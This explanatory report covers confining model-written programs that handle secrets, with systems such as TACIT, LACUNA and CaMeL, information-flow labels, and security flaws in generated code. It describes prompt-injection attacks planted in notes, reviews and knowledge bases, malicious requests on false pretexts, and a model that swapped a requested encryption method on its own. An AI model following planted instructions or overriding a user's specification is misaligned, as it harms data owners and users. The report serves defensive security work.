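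In their example, an insurer must decide whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a medicine for diabetes and weight loss. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood sugar measure, body mass index (BMI), and whether the cheaper treatments that the insurer requires first have failed. Ordinary code then approves patients with diabetes, as well as those whose BMI is at least 30 and whose earlier treatment failed. It denies everyone else.

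The example also shows how a procedure can depart from its description. The workflow file requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the program printed beside it checks the blood sugar measure instead. The BMI check could be inside the extraction step, whose code the example leaves out. If it isn't, a BMI of 27.5 that the model misreads as 275 could lead to an approval. A reader can find this mismatch in a few minutes, but only by comparing the two listings.

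### Instructions that a model follows

An author model can also write its procedure in plain English for a trusted model to follow. A *skill*, for example, is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them. Written instructions can handle cases that a program's author didn't foresee, because the model following them can interpret what it reads.

A programming-language interpreter executes code by applying fixed rules for what each line does, whereas a model executes written instructions by reading them together with the data and generating a continuation, so its behaviour depends on both. Trooskens and colleagues found that their generated code always gave the same output for the same input, but a model handling each request directly did so 95% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

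A bigger problem is that anything the model reads can steer it. If a trusted model follows instructions from an untrusted author while reading patients' notes, both the author and whoever wrote the notes can influence what it does. English can also express any request, whereas a programming language can leave out commands, so the author is limited only by the tools and data that the executor has. Running the model on the hospital's own computers keeps the notes from an outside provider, but it doesn't ensure that the model does only what the user intended.

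*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. When the system reaches an instruction in English, a model translates it into code, and a compiler checks the code before any of it runs. In one example, the code would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return text where the program requires a number. The compiler rejects all of the code, so the balance doesn't change. The compiler can also restrict which tools and data the code may use.

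Zhao and colleagues accept that untrusted text in the prompt will influence the model, and their checks limit only what the resulting code can do. With these checks, their system solved 76.0% of 392 benchmark agent tasks, about the same as an ordinary agent. The checks don't establish that the code is correct, because a wrong balance is still a number and can pass them.

### Writing once and running many times

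In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues had a strong model write a tool for a cheaper model to use. GPT-4 received three solved examples of a task, wrote a Python function to solve them, and then wrote tests from three more examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much, only had to turn each new problem into a call to that function. Its accuracy at finding a meeting time that suited everyone rose from 18.9% to 100%, while GPT-4 without the tool reached 55.6%.

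Cai and colleagues divided the work between two models to save money, but the same division suits sensitive data. The strong model sees six examples, which could be invented, and a local model could handle all the real cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 79.7% of a set of logic puzzles using GPT-4's code, but 36.8% when given GPT-4's written reasoning instead. This result favours code over prose, although both models are long out of date and the reasoning wasn't written as reusable instructions.

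The tests did little to improve the tools. Error messages led GPT-4 to correct a mistake in only two of 60 trials, and the testing stage was designed to repair the tests, not the function.

Trooskens and colleagues put generated code through four stages before deployment. Security scanners look for known weaknesses, then other tools check syntax and types. The system runs the code on test inputs in a sandbox, then compares the outputs with known correct answers. If the code fails a stage, the model gets the error report and tries again.

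A test of this approach used 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and filling in its inputs. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, while asking a model directly took 552 tokens per request. The two approaches therefore used the same number of tokens at about 17 requests (9,600 ÷ 552), and at 1,000 requests asking directly had used 57 times as many. These figures leave out the human work of describing the workflow and preparing correct answers, which could easily cost more than the tokens.

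That work is hard to avoid, because the code for 16 of the 400 tasks ran without errors but produced wrong values, and only the comparison with correct answers revealed this. In a separate test, the security stage flagged 15 of 20 vulnerable samples and none of 20 harmless ones.

### When stored procedures go wrong

A stored procedure can also become wrong after it has passed every check. If a bank moves a column or a service changes its interface, the program will often stop with a visible error. Pawlak and colleagues cite a study of web services in which 87.3% of those that made incompatible changes had not first marked the affected operations as outdated.

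Changes in meaning are worse because the program keeps running. A hospital might redefine a status code from "discharged" to "transferred", and a stored program would still count those patients as discharged. A model that writes new code each time might adapt if the new description mentions the change, but then the results would not be reproducible. Pawlak and colleagues suggest storing the metadata with the program and warning the user when new data has different types, ranges or categories. They haven't tested this, and they note that the warning would miss a redefined code if the set of codes stayed the same.

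Checks on the results can catch some of these errors. In the bank-statement system, software flags holdings whose value doesn't match other estimates, such as quantity times price. A person also compares each account's sum with the total printed on the statement before the figures enter the portfolio. These checks work because the statement contains the same information twice, which many datasets don't.

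Shared libraries can spread a mistake further. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey, describes CRAFT, a system that turns GPT-4's solutions into a collection of reusable code. Pawlak and colleagues give the author model stored procedures as examples when it writes new ones, so a bad entry can affect procedures that never call it. Someone could also plant a bad entry on purpose. They cite research in which a few texts planted in a large knowledge base controlled a model's answers to chosen questions. They recommend that organisations validate procedures before sharing them, track versions and record which data structure each procedure is for.

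### When a model has to read the data

A fixed program can't summarise arbitrary letters of complaint, so a model has to read them. Pawlak and colleagues exclude such tasks from the scope of their method, but suggest that a program could call a local model for the fields that need it.

Trooskens and colleagues measured the difference on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, with many errors in the scanned text. Fixed text patterns extracted 20.3% of key fields, such as invoice numbers and totals, while a model that read each invoice extracted 80.0%. A fixed workflow that called the same model for each extraction also extracted 80.0% of key fields, and it scored 80.4% on the individual lines of the invoices, compared with 74.5% for the model alone. Fixing the workflow in advance therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test, but a model still had to read every invoice. Fixed code may do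 much better if each program handles a single layout, as in the bank-statement system, but writing a program for every vendor takes more work.

Database companies now offer model calls inside SQL. On the data platform Snowflake, a query can have a model read every product review, judge its tone and label the complaint as one about shipping, quality, service or pricing. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 465 tasks that required them to write such queries, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 70.3% right. The model behind a function may change, so a stored query can start giving different results even if neither the query nor the data has changed. For this reason, the researchers couldn't compare results with stored answers and had to rerun the correct query alongside each attempt.

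A procedure can also look like an ordinary declarative query while calling a model that reads confidential text. A reviewer therefore has to check which functions a query calls, and the organisation has to know where the model behind each function runs.

The harm such a model can do depends largely on what it may return. If it can only choose one of four complaint labels, hidden instructions in a review can at worst make it choose the wrong one. But even a narrow answer can matter. In the insurance workflow, one wrong "yes" for diabetes gets the drug approved, and checking the answer's format won't detect the error. A summary can repeat anything in its source text, so the system that runs the model has to control who receives the summary and what else the model can do.

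## Confining a procedure that handles secrets

A hospital that runs a model-written program on patients' records has to let the program read them, so Premise 2 depends on stopping the program from passing on what it has read. Lampson (1973) described the same problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, and asked how to ensure that the program can send information only to the customer.

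Such a program can hurt the customer by doing its job badly, which at least leaves wrong outputs as evidence, or by leaking the data, usually without any sign. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but thought technical safeguards could prevent leaks. *Confinement* means preventing a running procedure from passing what it reads to anyone not entitled to it. It doesn't guarantee that the procedure will still work.

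A confined program must keep nothing from one run to the next, or it could collect one customer's data and leak it later. Forbidding it to call any other program would be safest but is impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system. Lampson therefore allowed calls to programs that the customer either trusts or also confines. For example, if a hospital's program uses a language model to summarise a patient's notes, that model must be trusted or confined too.

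Lampson divided possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels include files that an outsider can read later. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, carry information that the program's owner is supposed to get. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed, were never meant to carry information. The customer can prevent leaks through legitimate and covert channels by fixing in advance what they may show, but this can be inefficient, for instance if the computer has to slow every run to the same speed. A more efficient option is to accept a small leak and limit its rate. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

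### What it means to leak nothing

*Non-interference*, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, gives confinement a precise goal: changing the secrets must never change anything that an outsider can see. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, this means:

P(x, s₁) = P(x, s₂) for every x, s₁ and s₂

Here x is the public input, s₁ and s₂ are any two possible values of the secret, and P(x, s) is the part of the program's output that outsiders can see. Suppose a payroll program sends its supplier a message when it finishes. The program can satisfy the definition if the message is always "done", but not if it includes the total wage bill, because different salaries would produce a different message. The employer may see the total, since the employer isn't an outsider.

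Most practical guarantees are weaker because they are *termination-insensitive*, meaning they ignore what an outsider could learn from whether the program finishes. Programs that call language models also need a version of the definition that allows for randomness. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) provides one that compares the probabilities of different outputs.

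### What a sandbox can't see

Generated code needs a sandbox because filters can fail to stop harmful code, as PandasAI's did in NVIDIA's test. The library's maintainers later added a model that checks the code and an option to run it in an isolated container. NVIDIA expects attackers to find ways past the checking model, and recommends isolation because it limits the damage to one session or user even when the code is malicious.

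However, a sandbox doesn't track how data moves through the operations it permits. Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a private file and then sends a message to the cloud model that runs the agent. The agent needs permission for both. If the message contains the file, the secret leaves the organisation, and the sandbox doesn't block it because the read and the message are each permitted.

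This weakness matters much less if the sandbox has no way out, as in the bird-strike example. Such a sandbox may be enough for an organisation whose procedures only calculate answers for their own users, and it is much simpler than the systems described below. Those systems are for cases where the author model needs to keep working with the results, or the procedure has to send something to someone else.

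### Secrets in a wrapper

TACIT, a system built by Odersky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, tries to close the gap by checking the code itself. The author model, a cloud model that the researchers treat as a possible attacker, writes short programs in Scala 3, whose compiler can track capabilities.

A *capability* is an unforgeable program value that grants permission for one effect or resource. For example, code can write to a particular file only if it holds the capability for that file. A function's type is the compiler's description of what the function takes and returns. In Scala 3, an experimental feature makes the type also record which capabilities the function holds. A function that holds none is *pure*, meaning it can calculate a result from its input but can't write to a file, contact a server or print anything.

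When a program reads a file that the owner has marked as secret, the contents arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can't take them out. It can only give the wrapper a pure function to apply to them, and the result comes back in another wrapper. A program could therefore count the words in a secret contract, but the count would be secret too.

The compiler checks each program before it runs. Its "safe mode" also forbids language features that could bypass the tracking. If a program fails the check, the author model receives the compiler's error message and can try again. This feedback is much safer than the run-time logs discussed earlier, because the rejected program hasn't read any files.

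Permissions are also temporary. A program has to request access to a particular folder, set of websites or set of commands, and the access ends with the block of code that requested it. The compiler rejects code that would keep the access after the block ends.

When a task requires a model to read the text, the program can pass the wrapper to a trusted local model, which reads the contents and returns its answer in a wrapper. This model has no tools, and it must not carry text from one request into the next. The compiler can't check that last condition, so whoever runs the model has to ensure it. These restrictions apply Lampson's rule about calling other programs to a language model.

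TACIT has two output channels. When a program prints a wrapped value, the user's terminal shows the contents, but the model that wrote the program receives only the text `Classified(****)`.

### Summarising a contract without seeing it

Odersky and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to compare secret contracts and summarise what has changed. With just one contract to summarise, an acceptable program could look like this:

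```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val contract = readClassified("/contracts/supplier.txt")
  chat("Summarise this contract", contract)
}
println(summary)
```

The first line requests access to a folder. The second reads the contract into a wrapper, and the third sends the wrapper to the local model, which returns a wrapped summary. The last line prints it, showing the summary to the user and asterisks to the author model.

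If the user then asks how long the summary is, the author model can write a second program to measure it. The wrapped summary is still available, though access to the folder has ended. Again, only the user sees the answer.

The compiler would reject this line, which tries to print the contract from inside the wrapper:

```scala
contract.map { text => println(text) }
```

`map` applies a function to the wrapped contents. Inside that function, `text` is the plain text of the contract, so printing it would show it to the author model. But printing requires a capability, which makes the function impure. The compiler therefore rejects the program, so it never runs. In the researchers' tests, the compiler also rejected similar code that an agent wrote to print an access key. It would have done so whether the agent was malicious, misled or careless.

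A contract could still contain text meant to mislead the local model. That model has no tools, so it can't act on such text, but it can write a bad summary. The compiler doesn't check whether a summary is accurate.

Hiding the data also makes some errors harder to repair. If a function fails while working on wrapped contents, the error message could reveal part of the secret, so TACIT withholds it. In one set of tests, the author model was warned that code failing this way would appear to have worked while the user saw nothing. It was told to write code that returns an explanatory message in cases it could foresee, such as a missing record.

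### How well TACIT worked

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 trials in which the user's own request was malicious. Five of those asked for secrets directly, and six used a false pretext, such as an emergency. The researchers ran all 131 trials for each of two models, with and without the wrapper. This table shows how often no secret appeared in the agent's output:

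| Model | Trials | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 with malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 with malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

The unprotected agents revealed secrets to malicious users more often than the totals suggest, because most trials involved injections instead. Without the wrapper, MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in eight of the 11 trials with malicious requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in two.

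The perfect scores with the wrapper are expected, because the compiler should reject any program that would reveal a secret. They are useful evidence that the software works as intended, but 131 trials can't rule out flaws in the compiler or in TACIT's library. The basic rules for tracking capabilities have machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own proof.

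Both agents completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax M2.5's rose from 88.3% to 90.0%. The researchers suspect Claude's large improvement is partly an artefact of the test. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

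Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. Across two models and 1,926 attacked trials, the benchmark counted one successful attack. The user had asked for a particular hotel, and the attacker had used that hotel's reviews to recommend another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker. The researchers reasonably argue that this wasn't a failure of confinement, because the user was allowed to see the reviews.

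Two more benchmarks tested whether writing Scala makes agents less capable. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala programs than when they called tools in the usual way. At most 7.9% of those programs needed a retry because of a compiler error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repairs, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

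However, the τ²-bench tools returned ordinary records that the agents could read. The results suggest that models can write Scala well enough, but they don't measure how much harder tasks become when the data is hidden. The AgentDojo adaptation is a better test of this because it wrapped emails, files, messages and bank transactions. Its completion rates, shown in a later table, were less impressive.

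### Letting a local model write code inside the wrapper

In TACIT, the author model has to write every function before anyone opens the wrapper. If it doesn't know how a contract is laid out, it may write a function that looks for the renewal date in the wrong place. The local model can read the contract and answer in words, but doesn't write code to process it.

LACUNA, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, removes this restriction. The author model can include a request to the trusted local model in the function it gives the wrapper. When the program runs, the local model reads the contract and writes code for that particular document. The compiler then checks the new code under the same rule, so that code must also be pure. The author model does not see the contract or the code that the local model writes.

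This is more flexible, but it requires the local model to be good at writing Scala. On τ²-bench, Zhao and colleagues compared LACUNA with an agent that called the same tools in the usual way. Their abstract describes the results as on par, but their table gives a clear advantage to the ordinary agent. These are the percentages of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash, the stronger of their two models, solved:

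| Tasks | Ordinary tool calls | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| Airline | 75.5% | 70.0% |
| Telecom | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| All 392 | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weaker model, solved 33.2% of tasks with ordinary tool calls and 29.1% with LACUNA. In the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the model's code, which is a concern for anyone who plans to use a small local model this way. Zhao and colleagues expect training on this kind of code to help, and suggest that models may have seen less Scala than Python.

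LACUNA also let through eight of 1,898 attacks when the researchers adapted AgentDojo to it. They explain that the compiler can stop a misled model from using a permission it doesn't have, but not from misusing one that the task requires. For example, an agent that needs to send messages can still send the wrong one. Developers therefore have to work out which permissions each piece of code needs, which the compiler can't do for them, and grant as few as possible.

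### Trusting the planner instead of the data

TACIT protects secrets from the model that writes the program, whereas a better-known line of work trusts that model and protects it from the data. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads emails or web pages. A *quarantined* model reads them but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between the two models.

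If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name such as `$VAR1`. It then tells the controller to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`, store the summary as `$VAR2`, and show it to the user. The privileged model sees only the names, so instructions hidden in the email can't reach it. It may see the quarantined model's answer directly if the controller can check that answer against a fixed list, such as a set of categories.

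The two designs place their trust very differently:

| | Dual LLM pattern | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Model that plans the work | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Model that reads the content | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Main danger | Hidden instructions take control of the planner | The planner or its provider obtains a secret |

If a hospital followed the dual LLM pattern with two models hosted by the same outside company, hidden instructions in a patient's notes wouldn't reach the planner, but the notes themselves would still go to the company. The pattern also offers little protection if somebody has tampered with the planner. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it made assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The pattern also assumes that users never paste untrusted text into their requests.

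Data can do harm without containing any instructions, even when the planner is trustworthy. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has to pay an invoice on which an attacker has put their own account number. The agent can follow the right steps and still pay the attacker.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this problem. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, a special interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against that tool's policy. A payment tool could, for example, require the account number to come from a trusted source. The CaMeL paper calls the records "capabilities", but they describe data, unlike the capabilities in TACIT, which grant permissions to code.

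Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with CaMeL on AgentDojo, using the scores that CaMeL's designers had published. Zhao and colleagues later added LACUNA. These are the percentages of user tasks that each system completed:

| Model and tasks | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, office | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
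| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini-high, banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini-high, office | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| o4-mini-high, Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| o4-mini-high, travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's scores comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini-high TACIT was 29 points behind on office tasks and 21 on Slack. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL failed almost all the travel tasks. Both models are from 2025, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. All three systems blocked nearly every attack.

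### Labels that stay with the data

CaMeL's records are a form of *information-flow control*, in which software attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. A confidentiality label limits who may receive a value, and an integrity label shows how much the value can be trusted.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the data and t is its level of trust. If a program combines data with two different labels, the result gets the stricter of each part:

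(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) gives (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Suppose an agent combines data from a trusted ledger, which only the finance and legal teams may read, and a suspicious web page, which anyone may read. The result is suspicious, and only finance and legal may read it. The software can then stop the agent from emailing the result to a customer or using it to choose where to send a payment.

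Labels can only get stricter under this rule, so an agent that reads one suspicious page may be unable to do much afterwards. In Girrens and Wang's tests on AgentDojo, turning on information-flow control reduced successful attacks to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed without an attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the lost tasks required the agent to act on outside information, such as the amount shown on a bill it had to pay, and the integrity rules prohibited this. An organisation that cares only about secrecy might lose fewer tasks by enforcing only the confidentiality labels.

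Kravchenko and colleagues try to recover some of the lost work. Their system can send a temporary copy of the agent to read a suspicious document. The copy returns only an answer in a fixed form, and the original agent keeps its permissions. The system can also ask a person or an approved program to authorise a single action. In their tests, it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. Since the system allows authorised exceptions, they don't claim it provides general non-interference.

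Labels are also easy to implement incorrectly. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking, one within its restricted Python and the other where the interpreter connects to the ordinary software around it. They therefore built a small programming language, LLMBDA, in which every value has a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive non-interference, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running.

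In LLMBDA, the conversation with the model also has a label, which covers everything the program has sent to the model, and whatever the model writes inherits that label. This answers Odersky and colleagues' criticism that in CaMeL, a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT avoids the problem by never putting the secret into the author model's conversation. That is better for keeping data from an outside provider, because even a correct label doesn't stop the provider from reading a prompt it has received.

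On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMBDA completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's score. The LLMBDA agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof guarantees that the software follows the labels, but people still have to choose the right labels and decide when to make exceptions.

### When the result has to be published

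Non-interference rules out some reasonable uses of private data. The average age of a hospital's patients depends on their records, so a program that publishes it violates non-interference. Earlier researchers handled such cases by confining untrusted analysis programs and adding noise to their results.

They relied on *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's record can affect the probability of any result. Adding or removing one person's record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, where the number ε sets the limit. If ε is 0.1, for example, including a particular patient makes no result more than about 10.5% more likely.

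Airavat, a 2010 system from the University of Texas at Austin, let outside analysts supply code that processed sensitive records. The operating system stopped this code from sending data elsewhere. Analysts had to declare the range of values the code could produce, and Airavat enforced that range. Trusted software then combined the values and added enough noise to hide any one person's contribution.

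GUPT, a system from 2012, could run an existing analysis program without changes. It split the records into blocks, ran the program separately on each block, averaged the results, and added noise. Suppose 100,000 patients are split into 1,000 blocks, and the program must return an age between 0 and 100. One patient's record affects only one block, so it can change the average by at most 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1 years. With ε at 0.1, the noise would typically be about 0.1 years ÷ 0.1, or one year.

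Neither method depends on who wrote the program, so both could work for code from an author model. But each published answer uses up some of a fixed privacy budget, because many noisy answers combined can reveal what a single answer hides. The approach also suits only statistics, because the noise that hides one patient in an average would make a letter to that patient useless.

### What confinement leaves open

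Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from TACIT's guarantee. A program's running time can depend on the secrets it handles, and the compiler doesn't check for this. Kravchenko and colleagues also exclude timing from their guarantee. GUPT limited the problem by giving the program a fixed amount of time for each block, much as Lampson had suggested. Another defence is to tell the author model nothing about the run, including when it finished. This is easy for a stored program that runs without a model, but harder for an agent that is waiting to plan its next step.

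Whether a program finishes can also reveal something about a secret. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on this leak. If a program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% of the time with another, what an outsider sees in the two cases can differ by at most the average of those figures, 3%. They measure the difference by adding up the gaps in probability between the two cases for each possible result of a finished run, then halving the total. The limit applies to one run, so an executor that automatically repeats failed runs could reveal more.

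External commands are a more ordinary weakness. A TACIT program may need to start another program, such as one that compares two versions of a file. The Scala compiler can't check what that other program does, so the guarantee depends on which commands the operator allows. Odersky and colleagues recommend keeping the list of allowed commands short and also running TACIT inside a sandbox.

None of these systems ensures that the answer is right. Lampson observed that bad work at least leaves evidence, but somebody has to be able to see it. An ordinary coding agent might notice that it has calculated a patient's age as 212 and correct its code. In TACIT, the author model gets only asterisks in place of the age, so the user has to notice the mistake.

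## Unintended security flaws in generated code

Premise 3 requires the procedure to do what the user asked and nothing else. The most ordinary way to violate this premise is by mistake. A *flaw* is a security weakness that the author model introduces unintentionally, unlike a hidden payload, which someone adds on purpose.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that looks up patients by surname. The author model could write this line of Python:

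```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
```

The line builds a database command by joining pieces of text. It works for Smith and Jones. If the surname is O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name early, and the database tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. That only causes an error, but someone who chose the text carefully could make the database return every patient's record. This is SQL injection, and the standard fix is to send the surname separately:

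```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = ?", (surname,))
```

The question mark holds a place for the surname, and the database never treats what goes there as a command.

Both versions pass a test that searches for Smith. Functional tests check how a program handles the inputs its users expect, so they miss security flaws that only unexpected inputs trigger. A user who looks only at the results has no reason to prefer the second version.

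### Scanners, exploits and paired tests

Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021, according to Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests*, 2026). Researchers have since changed how they measure security, so figures from different years and tests are hard to compare.

Static scanning, which searches code for known risky patterns without running it, takes the fewest resources of the methods for finding flaws. Different scanners often give different results. Kadam cites research in which a scanner called Bandit flagged 28–46% of a set of generated programs, while another, CodeQL, flagged 9.1–17% of the same programs. In a separate test, CodeQL found only 27 of 120 Java vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand. False alarms are also common. At least 76% of the warnings from one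 scanner for C and C++ were irrelevant.

Some flaws leave no recognizable pattern in the code. If a program doesn't check whether a user may see a record, every line in it can still look normal. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) scanned code for 101 short Python tasks and got no warnings about missing permission checks, probably because general rules can't detect one in a standalone script.

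Researchers can instead run the program and attack it with a prepared exploit. A successful attack proves that the program is vulnerable, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is secure, because another attack might still succeed. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes such tests as an upper bound on security.

A program that does nothing resists every attack, so the better benchmarks pair exploits with functional tests. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic study of secure code generation, report three rates. If a model attempts N tasks once each, F of its programs work, and B both work and resist the exploits, then:

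- functional rate = F / N
- functional and secure rate = B / N
- security among working programs = B / F

The choice of rate can reverse a conclusion. These are the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a 2025 model, on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks:

| Method | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure among working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
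| Request with a security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| Model criticises and rewrites its code | 59.7% | 57.1% | 95.8% |
| Agent with files and a command line | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Self-criticism produced fewer programs that were both functional and secure than a plain request did, although it has the best result in the last column. In one task, the model replaced the requested encryption method with a stronger one, and the software that had to decrypt the result could no longer read it.

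### How often current models write flaws

The hardest recent test is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026), which is built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each one, the researchers removed the vulnerable code at three scales (the affected functions, the affected files, and a larger part of the project) and asked an agent to write it again each time. The resulting 450 tasks described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether the original attack still succeeded.

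Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6–91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both functional and secure most often, on 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so on 16.4–24.7%. About 64% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts worked but were vulnerable.

Insecure code can look good, as one attempt by another model, Kimi K3, shows. The task was to rebuild part of a Java application that imports uploaded archives. Kimi K3 read 11 related files, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project and ran 33 of its own checks. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The code used the default settings of a common parsing library, which let an uploaded file specify what types of object the program would create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe setting and passed all the tests.

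These rates don't apply to generated code in general, because Wu and colleagues deliberately drew the hardest public cases they could find in each language. Every task also came from a place where human programmers had already made a mistake. The differences between types of weakness are more useful. This table combines all six agents:

| Type of weakness | Functional and secure |
|---|---|
| Unsafe use of memory | 34.3% |
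| File and path handling | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 14.6% |
| Requests to forbidden destinations | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 0.7% |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. Information exposure means revealing data that the program should have withheld, and it is the type of flaw that matters most to someone with a confidential dataset. Agents did better when the defence was part of writing the code well, such as checking that a value fits in the memory set aside for it. They almost always failed when the defence was a rule that the specification didn't state, such as which fields a response may include. A human programmer might also miss such a rule, but hospital staff often know which details are confidential, while an author model that sees only column names may not.

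In this benchmark, agents that filled in a few functions did no better on the joint measure than agents that rebuilt much of a project. Wu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding code may lead agents to reproduce the original vulnerable version.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found a less severe but still poor result, an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. Veracode describes this as barely changed from 55% earlier. The company sells software security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its tests cover four programming languages and four categories of vulnerability. Of the 11 models in the latest round of 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. The best score had not improved since October 2025, when GPT-5 Mini scored 72% on Veracode's 80-task test.

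Veracode also finds almost no difference between large and small models, but stronger models did better in Kadam's tests of 13 models. On CWEval, the three strongest models wrote functional and secure code for 73–75% of tasks, compared with 45–49% for the three weakest. Stronger models score higher partly because more of their programs work, but their code also had fewer scanner warnings per thousand lines. Veracode's average covers many older and weaker models, and its four categories may include some on which even strong models do badly. Kadam's comparison seems the better guide for choosing an author model today, because it uses exploits and compares current models directly.

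Few of these failures happen because the model doesn't know the security rules. Patir and colleagues turned 456 published secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions and gave them to four systems. Average scores were at least 86.2% on every set of rules. The same systems scored far lower on writing secure programs, by an average of 48 percentage points on CWEval and 73 on BaxBench, a benchmark of whole web applications. Those gaps are hard to interpret because a quiz score and a programming score measure different things. The individual failures are clearer evidence. In one, a model followed the rule to validate a user's text but checked the wrong property, so the attack still worked.

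### Flaws that spread from existing code

Author models often see existing code before they write. An agent may read a whole project, and Pawlak and colleagues give the model stored procedures as examples. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues tested what happens when that code is insecure.

In their more controlled experiment, the researchers had agents using GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write one of 96 small web applications at a time. They ran every task with secure versions of other, unneeded applications in the project folder, with insecure versions, and with no other applications. Compared with having no other applications in the folder, insecure ones reduced the share of the agents' applications that were both functional and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones increased it by 4.4.

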